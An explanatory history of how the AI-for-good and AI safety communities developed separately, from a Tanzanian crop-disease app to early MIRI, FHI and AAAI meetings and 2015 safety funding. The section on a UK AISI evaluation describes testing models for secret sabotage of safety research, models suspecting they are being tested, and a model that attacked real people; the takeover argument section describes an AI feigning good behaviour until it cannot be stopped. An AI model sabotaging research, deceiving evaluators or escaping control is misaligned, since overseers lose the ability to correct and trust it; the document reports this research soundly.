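# Why the AI-for-Good and AI Safety Communities Developed Separately

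## What AI for good and AI safety are

AI for good, also called "AI for social good", is the use of artificial intelligence on social and development problems such as disease, hunger and schooling. "AI for Good" is also the name of a yearly United Nations summit. Development agencies, UN bodies and company programmes do most of the work. AI safety, in the narrower of its common senses, is research and policy that aims to prevent severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI, where catastrophic means on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control, or extinction. Private philanthropists, AI laboratories and, since 2023, governments pay for it.

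The AI-for-good and AI safety communities both took shape after about 2000, and both want AI to turn out well for people. But they have developed mostly separately, and the reasons aren't obvious. Comparing one project from each shows how they differ more clearly than definitions do.

### A crop-disease app in Tanzania

KilimoAI is a phone app for small-scale farmers (*kilimo* is Kiswahili for agriculture). The farmer photographs a sick maize or bean plant, and the app names the likely disease. Neema Mduma, a computer scientist at the Nelson Mandela African Institution of Science and Technology, built it with her colleague Hudson Laizer. According to the project's paper, *kilimoAI*, the team collected more than 500,000 leaf images in three regions between November 2023 and December 2025, and experts helped label them. The team then trained four models, which are programs that learn a task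 from examples, and chose one that reached 99.89% accuracy in the project's own evaluation.

Language matters a good deal for these tools. The app supports Swahili and relies on simple icons, as Mduma explains in *How Tanzanian Farmers Are Using AI App to Spot Crop Diseases Early*. The African Technology Policy Studies Network (ATPS) describes a similar tool in Twi, a language of Ghana. Many such languages are "low-resource", meaning that little digital text exists for training AI. AI for Development (AI4D), a programme that Canadian, Swedish and British public bodies fund in poorer countries, funded the Twi tool. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua et al., 2026) reports on five pilots in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar and lists language coverage among the main obstacles.

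The client is a farmer, such as Roland Daniel Sarikikya, whom Cheng profiles in *AI Promises Cleaner Farming in Tanzania*. His four acres of maize support five children through school. He used to ask at the farm-supply shop what to spray, and such shops often push whichever pesticide earns them the most. For him, success means fewer wasted chemicals and a better harvest. Mduma's team also counts the farmers it reaches, which numbered 63,000 by August 2025 and are expected to number 400,000 by 2030. The funders are a different group from the farmers. Loyani (2024), in *Crop Disease Detector*, records that the Rockefeller Foundation, Google.org and the Canadian and Swedish development agencies funded an earlier app from Mduma's group for maize and banana diseases.

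What would show that the app works? The 99.89% is a figure about photographs of leaves, and a farmer can have the right diagnosis and still lose the crop. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), which the think tank drew up with 30 experts, sorts evidence into four levels:

1. The system performs as intended.
2. People use it and keep using it.
3. It changes what they know or do.
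4. It improves an outcome such as income, learning or illness, compared with a group that did not have it.

The playbook's levels were meant for chatbots, but they fit KilimoAI well enough, and its published numbers belong to the first two. Much larger projects have not reached the fourth level either. FarmerChat, an advice service, has about 1.6 million users in six countries. The Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation* reports that around seven in ten users in a Kenyan survey said they had acted on FarmerChat's advice, but randomised trials are still under way. The field often lacks the evidence it most respects, but it knows what that evidence would look like and could gather it in a few growing seasons.

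### A sabotage test in Britain

In 2023, Britain founded the first AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It is now called the AI Security Institute, and one of its jobs is to check alignment, or whether an AI system pursues what its designers or users intend.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would secretly sabotage research meant to make AI safer. One model simulated the human user and the computer system, and gave the model under test a series of tasks, such as writing training data to make another model less inclined to preserve itself. In some versions, the model to be altered was the one doing the work. Each task could be done badly on purpose. Another model then flagged suspicious transcripts, and people read a sample of the flagged ones.

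The team tested four models from Anthropic and OpenAI and found no confirmed sabotage. Every flagged case that a person read was a false alarm. Two of the models often refused to help, but they did so openly.

As Souly and colleagues acknowledge, this proves less than it might seem to. A model could hold back until it was confident that nobody would catch it. The models also sometimes suspected that they were being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility in 26.5% of cases, or 36.3% when it could reason at length first.

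It is harder to say who this work serves than when the client is a farmer with four acres. The institute works for the British government, and AI companies can learn from its results, but it hopes to protect everyone, including the many people who will never hear of the test. Success is also harder to measure than a harvest, because it means that a harm does not happen, and much of that harm would come from models that don't exist yet. Existing models can be dangerous too. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a model under test at the same institute attempted an attack on real people outside the exercise.

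The sabotage test is more typical of safety researchers' worries than of their publications. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and counted 2,182 on safety. Only 14 of those were mainly about scheming and deception. Nearly three-quarters were about working out what happens inside a model, attacking models to find their weaknesses, or training them to behave.

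### AI ethics, a third community

AI ethics studies the harms of present systems, such as bias, surveillance and decisions that nobody is accountable for. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) traces the field to older work on the social effects of algorithms, which gained momentum once systems in use visibly harmed people. One well-known case is a health-care algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care. Ethics researchers have their own conferences. In Silva's count, about one in ten ethics papers used data from human participants, compared with about one in a hundred safety papers.

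The AI ethics community overlaps with the other two and criticises both. It shares the safety community's concern about opaque models and human oversight, but Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, write that safety treats alignment as a problem of control, while ethics treats it as one of justice. *Ask before you Build* (2025), a paper on projects against human trafficking, argues that most AI-for-good work assumes a social problem can be reduced to a dataset and some automation. It recommends asking whether a tool should exist before designing it.

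### The same words for different things

"Good" is the loosest term. *From Vulnerable Data Subjects to Vulnerabilizing Data Practices* (2026) calls AI for social good a "capacious label", which seems fair. For Mduma's team, the good is crop survival. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, contrasts "social good" with safety, but mostly illustrates social good with conferences on fairness, accountability and ethics.

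The word "beneficial" has a similar problem. In development work, a benefit is something one can measure in a household or a classroom. An influential 2021 safety paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues also describes making machine learning "more beneficial", but it emphasizes long-term and "long-tail" risks (roughly, catastrophes), so the benefit is largely the harm avoided.

The word "responsible" causes the most confusion. AI4D promotes "safe, inclusive and responsible" AI and treats gender equality and disability inclusion as central to responsibility. Several AI companies publish Responsible Scaling Policies, which commit them to extra safeguards once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability in areas such as weapons or hacking. Silva points out that most such company frameworks have no trigger for discrimination. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses "Responsible AI" as an umbrella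 term for both ethics and safety researchers, and *The Difference Between AI Safety and Responsible AI*, a 2025 letter from the course provider DeepLearning.AI, argues for replacing "AI safety" with "responsible AI" altogether.

"Ethical" can be an ordinary adjective or refer to the field of AI ethics. Canada's International Development Research Centre set out an agenda for ethical and inclusive AI in 2018, but a funder can do that without being closely involved in AI ethics conferences.

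The meaning of "safe" also varies widely. For KilimoAI it includes recommending approved pesticides and explaining their proper use. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) notes that the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights counted discrimination as a safety matter, and *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023) reports that Vice President Kamala Harris argued for a similarly broad meaning around the time of the 2023 Bletchley summit. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?* uses a much narrower definition. It is a post on a forum for effective altruists, members of a movement that uses evidence and expected-value reasoning to choose causes. The post counts an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human abilities, as safe if deploying it carries no more than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. That definition is an outlier even among safety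 researchers, and it is far from what development agencies mean by the word.

Even the word "evaluation" means different things in the two fields. Souly and colleagues' paper is titled as an evaluation and uses simulated conversations, whereas a development economist would expect an evaluation to include a comparison group.

### How wide should "AI safety" be?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, start from the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They expect that many safety researchers would agree with this definition if asked, but argue that the field often uses narrower ones in practice. The Catastrophic Conception limits safety wholly or mainly to catastrophic harm from future systems. For example, the foremost stated reason for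 the AI Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers, is the risk that misaligned AI poses to civilisation. The Engineering Conception includes only work that uses the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating their likelihood. It would exclude the philosophical work on why an AI might seek power, which helped to start the field.

They argue for the wide meaning from two purposes the concept should serve, which are to explain why the field's central projects belong together and to help reduce harm. On the first, they observe that most technical safety work uses existing models and has no special tie to catastrophe. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from. On the second, they argue that a narrow concept rules out some projects and experts before anyone has weighed their merits. If two teams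 ran near-identical experiments, only the team that talked about future systems could call its work safety. A narrow concept could also let companies advertise their concern for safety while resisting regulation.

One objection to the wide meaning of "AI safety" is that it would draw effort away from preventing catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that this work would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect it wouldn't.

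The first argument seems stronger than the second. The second relies on comparing a community that ranks projects purely by the harm they would prevent with communities that rank them under a restriction, and the unrestricted community does better almost by construction. Whether real funders would rank projects that well under a wider label is an empirical question. A safety researcher could also reply that a small field gets good at something by leaving other things out.

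Even the wide meaning of AI safety does not include AI for good. Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not count work on systems that promote human flourishing as safety work. Making sure that KilimoAI never recommends an unapproved pesticide would count, but building KilimoAI would not.

### What the history has to explain

Most published studies of a "divide" in AI research measure the gap between safety and ethics, rather than the gap between safety and AI for good. Roytburg and Miller map co-authorship across safety and ethics, Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers from those two fields, and Silva sorts papers into ethics, safety, reliability and general machine learning. An AI-for-good project such as a crop-disease classifier would presumably fall under general machine learning, which also includes whatever doesn't fit the other three categories. These studies are good evidence about safety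 and ethics but at best indirect evidence about safety and AI for good, which may have separated for different reasons.

There are six candidate explanations. They overlap, since a funder can also decide who meets whom and what counts as proof.

- Founders. The people who started each community may have come from different professions and worried about different things from the outset.
- Funders. Effective altruism gave AI safety many of its early donors and staff, while aid budgets and company programmes paid for much of AI for good.
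- Meetings. People who never share a conference have few chances to share a project.
- Vocabulary. This could be a cause of the separation or only a symptom, and the order of events should help to tell which.
- Standards of evidence. A randomised trial of crop yields and a simulated sabotage test answer to different referees.
- Beliefs about how far AI will go. Someone who expects transformative AI soon, meaning AI that changes society as deeply as the industrial revolution did, may see a crop app as a side issue. Someone who expects one more useful tool may find the sabotage test a strange way to spend public money.

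## 2000 to 2010: where each community began

Beliefs about how far AI will go have the longest history of the six explanations. In 1951 Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, wrote that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes this passage in a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, along with a 1959 passage by the mathematician I. J. Good. Good imagined a machine that could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. He later called this an "intelligence explosion".

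Turing and Good were insiders. The people who built organisations around the worry, from 2000 on, mostly weren't.

### The Singularity Institute and the core argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist without a university post, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, writes in its own history that the founders originally wanted to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its early tax forms, quoted in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, gave the mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". According to MIRI, Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that giving such a machine human values would be a problem in its own right. The institute then moved most of its research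 to that problem.

Yudkowsky, in *Creating Friendly AI*, a manuscript of nearly 300 pages from 2001, tried to work out what it would take. The endorsements in its front matter come from the technology chief of an AI company and from Eric Drexler, who wrote a well-known book on nanotechnology. The idea reached academic philosophy through Nick Bostrom at Oxford. Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), discussed "superintelligence", an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, later condensed the case into a few pages for the institute. Put together, the argument runs like this:

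1. Machines could come to exceed people in every field, including AI research. Such a machine could improve its own design, and the improved version could do so again.
2. This could happen quickly. Bostrom thought the last stretch, from roughly human level to far beyond it, might take days rather than years.
3. Intelligence doesn't bring human values with it. A machine could be brilliant and want only to make as many paperclips as possible.
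4. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and materials, and people need those to live. The machine needs no malice to be dangerous, only indifference.
5. A machine with a goal has a reason to protect it, because a changed goal is less likely to come about. It might therefore behave well until nobody could stop it.

So the makers would have to get the goals right before the first such machine existed, and testing it might not reveal a mistake. The fifth step also offers some hope, because a machine that started out friendly would try to stay friendly, much as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people.

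A lot depends on how fast the machine improves, because slow improvement would give people time to notice errors and fix them. Yudkowsky and colleagues acknowledged that returns might diminish as a machine used up the easy improvements. They still expected rapid improvement, partly because plenty of spare computer hardware might be available when the right software arrived. These arguments rested on plausibility, and there was little to measure. Bostrom cites only one experiment, in which a person played a confined machine trying to talk its handlers into releasing it. His source is a 2002 web page by Yudkowsky.

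Both papers acknowledge that nobody knew when such AI would arrive, but argue that the stakes justify work even if an early arrival is unlikely. In 2003, a reader who distrusted arguments that multiply small probabilities by enormous stakes would have found little other reason to work on the problem.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky both cared about poverty. Bostrom lists disease and poverty among the things that a superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology could eliminate, and concludes that the safest course is to build one "with great care, as soon as possible". If he was right, the best way to help the poor was to build that one machine correctly, and improving clinic schedules in Ethiopia would matter very little by comparison. He also opens the paper by calling the ethics of superintelligence "quite distinct" from the ethics of existing automation, a distinction that became one of the boundaries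 of the field he helped found.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

Universities had little money for this research. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of the institute's researchers, explains that academic funders prefer topics with prestige, a track record and a home discipline. Bostrom's institute had none of these when it opened at Oxford in 2005. That year James Martin, a writer on computing, gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history. A small portion of it paid for the institute, according to *The Misfit Prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom.

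In 2005 the Future of Humanity Institute had broader interests than AI safety. Its first major project, with European Union funding, was on the ethics of human enhancement, such as drugs that improve thinking. The institute had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they sometimes worked on less relevant topics to bring in money. When it held a conference on global catastrophic risks in 2008, AI was one subject among several, and Yudkowsky was one of the speakers. Its focus moved towards AI after 2009, when Bostrom was writing a book on threats to humanity's survival and the chapter on AI grew into a book of its own. The institute hired two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Oxford closed it in April 2024. In its closing statement, the institute noted that leading AI laboratories and government agencies had by then taken up its topics.

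Meanwhile, the two institutes were creating their own venues for discussion. In November 2006 the Oxford group helped start *Overcoming Bias*, a blog on rationality that led to the forum LessWrong. Yudkowsky's essays built up LessWrong's readership. The Singularity Institute also ran a yearly Singularity Summit, and the fourth step of the argument draws heavily on a talk Steve Omohundro gave there in 2007. Someone could follow the whole debate in these years without reading the proceedings of a mainstream AI conference.

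### From village computer rooms to phone records

AI for development grew out of "information and communication technologies for development" (ICT4D or ICT-D), the use of computers, phones and the internet to help poor countries. *The ICT4D 2.0 Manifesto* (Heeks, 2009) starts its history in Kolkata in 1956, with the first digital computer used in a developing country. For decades afterwards, the main users were governments, for their own administration, and then companies.

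Interest in using digital technology for development grew with the internet and the Millennium Development Goals. The goals, forerunners of today's Sustainable Development Goals, came out of a UN declaration in September 2000 and set targets on poverty, health, education and gender equality. According to Heeks, the internet provided a means of delivering the goals, which in turn gave the technology a purpose. The G8 group of rich countries set up a task force on digital technology for development in 2000, the same year three people founded the Singularity Institute. UN summits on the "information society" followed in 2003 and 2005.

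The typical project was the telecentre, a room with a few internet-connected computers in a poor rural area. Heeks sums up the results as "failure, restriction, and anecdote". Many telecentres closed or never delivered, each reached few people, and much of the evidence for them came from self-interested stories. Development researchers responded by asking for objective evaluation, which helps explain why their successors care so much about comparison groups.

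They also turned to mobile phones, which many poor people already had. By 2009 fewer than 0.5% of African villages had an internet link through a computer, while mobile networks reached more than two-thirds of the continent's people. *ICT4D 3 Digital for Development Paradigm* (2022) describes how, over the same period, the field came to see the poor as innovators and producers rather than consumers of information.

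Nathan Eagle, a researcher who lived in Kenya and held posts at two Boston-area universities, used billing records from British phone calls to test a sociological theory about the value of distant acquaintances. Regions whose calls were more geographically diverse were less deprived. This is only a correlation, and prosperity may give people friends further away. But it suggested that phone companies in poor countries held social statistics that their governments lacked. Eagle presented this work at a conference at Princeton. Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the main computing society, traces AI for development to that conference because the work intrigued Eric Horvitz.

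### One president, two questions

For a short time in 2009, Horvitz was working on both the long-term future of AI and its use in poor countries. He was a scientist at Microsoft Research and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. In 2008 he had commissioned a panel on AI's long-term future, which he chaired with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. They published their interim report in August 2009. On August 1 and 2, about fifty people met in Berkeley to discuss computer science for poor countries, according to *Global Development Workshop* from the Computing Community Consortium (CCC), which supports new research directions in American computing. Eagle and Horvitz proposed "Artificial Intelligence for Development", or AI-D, in the workshop's proceedings.

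The panel met in person at Asilomar, California, on 21 and 22 February 2009. Horvitz and Selman chose the place partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. But they were careful about the comparison. The biologists had met during a moratorium, when their science was moving fast, while AI researchers openly called their own progress a little disappointing.

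*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) describes three subgroups. One, on pace, concerns and control, considered the fears of lay people, futurists and science-fiction writers. It reviewed earlier writing on an intelligence explosion. Its members were sceptical overall about such an explosion, a "coming singularity" and large-scale loss of control, but agreed that research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion and technical work on how likely its different versions were.

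The same subgroup advised scientists to tell the public that the radical outcomes were unlikely, explain why experts felt comfortable, and refocus attention on "actionable, shorter-term challenges". A second subgroup worked on those challenges, discussing privacy, machines that can explain their reasoning, the handover of control between people and machines, and the use of AI in malware by criminals or hostile governments. The third dealt with law and ethics, including who is liable when an autonomous system does something costly that nobody foresaw.

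### The symposium and the earthquake

Thirteen months after Asilomar, on 22-24 March 2010, Eagle and Horvitz ran the first symposium on AI for Development, at Stanford. None of the other six symposia that AAAI lists for that spring was about long-term risk, though perhaps nobody proposed one. In their preface to the proceedings (AAAI, 2010), they suggested that AI could extend medical care to remote regions through automated diagnosis, and help to find out which health and education programmes work. They wanted the meeting to be a "launching pad" for a research community. They also hoped to create what Horvitz called "a Switzerland for data sets", a shared store of data from phone companies and international agencies.

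AAAI's *AI-D 2010 Proceedings* (2010) has 28 papers on subjects such as famine prediction and routes for community health workers. One, on mining records of crop problems and their solutions, covers a similar subject to KilimoAI's. Another, on predicting which customers of Ethiopia's telephone company would fail to pay, has a less obvious benefit to the poor.

Horvitz and Eagle's own contribution, *People, Quakes, and Communications*, written with Horvitz's Microsoft colleague Ashish Kapoor, shows what the field could already do. It examined how much call volumes at phone towers in Rwanda could have revealed about the magnitude 5.9 earthquake that struck the Lac Kivu region of the neighbouring Democratic Republic of the Congo on 3 February 2008.

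The researchers used ten ordinary days to calculate each tower's average daily traffic and its usual variation. They then scored every day by how far traffic across all the towers departed from normal. The score spiked on the day of the earthquake.

To find the epicentre, they assumed that extra calls fall off with distance. If tower *i* normally handles *m* calls, give or take a standard deviation σ, then on the day of the earthquake its traffic *a* should follow

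$$a_i \sim N\left(m_i + \frac{\alpha}{D_i},\ \sigma_i^2\right)$$

where *D* is the tower's distance from the epicentre and α is the unknown strength of the effect. A computer searched for the location and the α that made the actual traffic most probable. Its answer was about 26 kilometres west of the position that the US Geological Survey gives. That seems good for a method that used no seismic instruments and only towers on one side of the earthquake.

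The third task mattered most for relief work, but its results were weaker. The team treated call traffic that stayed abnormal for days as a sign that people still needed help, and trained a model to predict which towers would show it. Three days after the earthquake, the model was right for 78% of towers, compared with 71% for always guessing the more common answer. The team multiplied the predictions by population density to map where help might do the most good, then calculated which ten places to survey first, weighing the information each would give against its distance from the capital.

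Nobody checked the map against damage on the ground. The team had data from only one earthquake, already two years in the past, and had not tested its central assumption that unusual calling means need. *Airtime Transfers and Mobile Communications* (Blumenstock, Eagle and Fafchamps, 2015) later found that Rwandans had called people affected by the disaster and sent them phone credit, though the credit totaled only about US$84. This shows that people used their phones to send help, but not that the towers with the longest disturbance served the people in most trouble. In the Center for Global Development's terms, the mapping paper provides the first level of evidence, that the system performs, at least in part.

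### Did the profession leave safety to outsiders?

During these thirteen months, AI researchers seem to have accepted the question about development and left the question about catastrophe to outsiders. Development got a symposium and plans for a lasting community, while the report on catastrophe recommended reassuring the public. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 panel members, including Andrew Ng and Tom Mitchell, but nobody from the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute. The interim report mentions the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the novelist Isaac Asimov, but not Bostrom or Yudkowsky. Horvitz is the only panel member who is also a symposium author.

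A working scientist could also join AI-D without revising any belief about AI. Shawndra Hill, who studied some 18,000 Ethiopian road accidents for the symposium, told Communications of the ACM that "The methods don't change" and that one could do the same analysis with American data. Researchers who took the catastrophe argument seriously had to accept that their field, though disappointed with its own progress, might produce something uncontrollable. They also had no dataset to start on.

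The AI profession did not exclude safety concerns. The president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence commissioned a panel on long-term AI futures, which recommended research on verifying how complex systems behave. Safety researchers would now consider that part of their field. There were also few safety researchers outside the profession for it to include. The Future of Humanity Institute had barely begun working on AI, and Yudkowsky and colleagues described the Singularity Institute as too small to do the necessary research itself.

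AI-D wasn't especially central to the profession either. The development field had rarely used AI, and most of the work at the symposium was preliminary. Emma Brunskill, who presented the work on health workers' routes, spoke of a tension between solving a problem and defining a new research area. Neither community had much standing in 2010, but development already had the backing of aid agencies and UN summits, while those making the catastrophe argument had a blog and a few donors.

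Selman's later account also suggests that opinion in the profession changed with the technology. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, he recalls that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". He says a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machines were beginning to see and hear, thanks largely to neural networks, a method that many researchers had abandoned. He still saw no consensus on what to do. He points out that the biologists of 1975 could physically contain a dangerous experiment, whereas the techniques behind a lethal drone are also needed in self-driving cars. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or a separate AI module that monitors the main one.

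Horvitz continued to pursue both questions. In 2014 he persuaded Stanford to host a hundred-year programme of studies on AI, which *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces to the 2008-2009 panel. His list of topics includes both loss of control and the slow arrival of useful AI in hospitals, which he says causes deaths. He expected the delays to continue to outweigh the concerns that some people had voiced about AI, but he also wrote that anxieties about loss of control needed study "even if they are unwarranted". By the 2016 workshops, in which he also had a part, benefit and safety had separate meetings.

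## 2011 to 2016: how each community found its funders

Around 2014 the two main institutes working on AI catastrophe, the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), had little more than $2 million a year between them. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) reports that the Future of Humanity Institute spent about $1 million a year and that MIRI took in $1,237,557. People who applied data science to charity and aid work also relied on small grants, though they could ask more kinds of donor. By the end of 2016 both communities had regular funders, but the two groups of funders had very different ideas of what made a good grant.

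Much of the new interest in AI safety came through effective altruism, although many effective altruists had first focused on poverty. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, looks for charities with strong evidence of saving or improving lives, such as those that prevent malaria. Toby Ord founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities, and was also a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute.

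Someone who ranks causes by expected value, the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability, can easily move from malaria to AI. Extinction would be so great a loss that slightly reducing its probability can outrank a proven health programme. *Worldview Diversification* (2016) describes people who would focus on the far future even if there were a 99% chance that the arguments for doing so were misguided. Holden Karnofsky, the GiveWell co-founder who wrote it, did not share their confidence, and his doubts affected how a very large fortune was divided.

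### Bostrom's book and the Puerto Rico conference

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made largely the same argument that he and Yudkowsky had been making for a decade, but it reached many more readers. Elon Musk and Bill Gates endorsed it, and the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) links the growth of Bostrom's institute to the book's success.

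GiveWell looked for sophisticated arguments against preparing for the risk and found most of them unconvincing. Many critics attacked the idea of conscious machines with hostile emotions, whereas Bostrom feared a machine that faithfully pursued a badly specified goal. GiveWell was also unsure about Bostrom's picture, because narrow AI systems might change the world long before a general one arrived, and progress might be slow. Chess programs, for example, took decades to go from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone.

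The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run group in Boston, then brought the AI profession and its outside critics together at a conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015 (Future of Life Institute, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico*, 2015). The institute's founders include Jaan Tallinn, who also co-founded Skype, and its president was the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. Horvitz and Selman, who had led the 2009 panel on AI's long-term future, were on the organising committee with the founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. This time Bostrom and Musk spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", and Yudkowsky was on its discussion panel with Shane Legg of DeepMind. The organisers kept journalists out so that people could speak freely.

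The four themes were law, economics, the creation of human-level AI and AI's long-term future. The economics session was on how to benefit from AI without harming the labour market. No session was about health, farming or poor countries.

The conference's open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), was more ambitious about such problems, calling the eradication of disease and poverty "not unfathomable". It asks for research to make AI robust and beneficial, which it explains as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". More than 8,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three leaders of the neural-network revival. One signatory, Michael Witbrock, listed AI4Good.org as an affiliation.

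But disease and poverty were a reason for the research rather than a subject of it. The topics GiveWell lists from the call for proposals include verification, security, human control, legal liability, autonomous weapons, privacy and unemployment. A researcher who wanted to predict famines would have had trouble finding a topic to apply under.

The letter doesn't mention losing control of AI, so it is also unclear how many signatories were worried about it. GiveWell acknowledged this, but thought the letter was a reason for concern either way, because either experts took the risk seriously or the people best placed to examine it had not engaged with it. The second half of this argument is weaker than it looks, because it supports the claim that people were neglecting the question, not that the danger was real.

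### The 2015 grants

Musk announced a $10 million donation to the Future of Life Institute on 15 January 2015, more than four times the combined yearly income of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER, 2015) reported that most of the money would go to technical AI research and the rest to fields such as economics, law and ethics.

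Nearly 300 teams applied for almost $100 million in total. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) announced 37 winners, who would share about $7 million over up to three years. Musk's money covered $6 million, and the Open Philanthropy Project, which had grown out of GiveWell, added $1,186,000. The average award was just under $200,000. The largest was $1.5 million, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015), and was probably the £1 million that went to a joint project of the Oxford and Cambridge institutes.

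Three of the projects aimed to teach AI systems what people prefer by having the systems observe human behaviour. Benja Fallenstein at MIRI proposed to study how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon planned to make AI systems explain their decisions, and Tom Dietterich at Oregon State planned to make them notice unfamiliar situations. Other grants went to Michael Webb at Stanford, for work on AI's economic effects, and to Heather Roff, who studied human control of weapons.

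Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and Veloso was a past president. Six years earlier, a panel of the same association had advised scientists to reassure the public about radical outcomes. Dietterich and Veloso were now accepting money to work on safety, though on problems familiar to AI researchers.

GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) reports that universities could take no more than 15% for overheads and that grantees had to report their progress once a year. Musk's donation had to be spent at $2 million a year for three years, so any one-year project would have left part of the budget unspent, a problem that Open Philanthropy's contribution solved. The organisers told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance. GiveWell suspected that this advice, together with the work of applying, deterred some strong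 teams from leading institutions. This may partly explain why deep learning, the neural-network method behind most later progress, was somewhat under-represented.

GiveWell planned to follow the projects' publications and conference presentations, but did not expect to know with confidence whether the projects were working. It mainly hoped to build a research field, so it was also concerned that applicants might lose interest in safety if their good proposals were rejected.

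The group making these decisions was small and closely connected. MIRI had submitted two proposals. Its former director worked at GiveWell, and its current director shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. GiveWell disclosed all this and judged that the review panel had favoured neither insiders nor mainstream academics. The list of winners is consistent with that judgement, although GiveWell was hardly neutral.

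### How a charity evaluator came to fund AI safety

Open Philanthropy grew out of a request for advice. In 2011 Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, were setting up a foundation called Good Ventures and asked GiveWell how to give away their fortune. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, GiveWell went on recommending proven health charities to ordinary donors and started GiveWell Labs to look for the best opportunities in any cause. GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, at first as a shared brand for GiveWell and Good Ventures staff (GiveWell 2014). It became an independent organisation in 2017 and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

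Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, had first heard the argument about AI risk in 2007 and was sceptical. He wondered why so few people with relevant expertise seemed concerned, and guessed that they had good reasons, such as that people might build AI as a tool that answers questions rather than an agent that acts on its own. In a September 2016 post for Open Philanthropy, he said he had changed his mind as he got to know AI researchers, watched the reaction to Bostrom's book and heard reports from Puerto Rico. He now believed that no academic field had the relevant expertise, because the risks didn't correspond to any near-term problem or any one branch of computer science.

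Karnofsky had also relaxed a principle that mattered a great deal for poverty work. He used to be pessimistic about any project without a feedback loop, meaning a chance to try something, see how it goes and adjust. A charity that hands out mosquito nets can work this way, but someone trying to prevent an accident with a machine that doesn't exist yet mostly can't. Reading the history of philanthropy persuaded him that careful reasoning could sometimes succeed without feedback, though he still preferred to have it.

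In 2016 Open Philanthropy called this approach "hits-based giving". Under it, a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 deaths counts the same as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. A funder who accepts this can back projects that are more than 90% likely to fail, and can't demand strong evidence in advance, because evidence usually exists only where others have already spent money. One of the main examples came from development work. It was the Green Revolution, which grew out of the Rockefeller Foundation's support for research on farming in poor countries. The approach would therefore have suited a speculative farming project as well as a speculative AI project.

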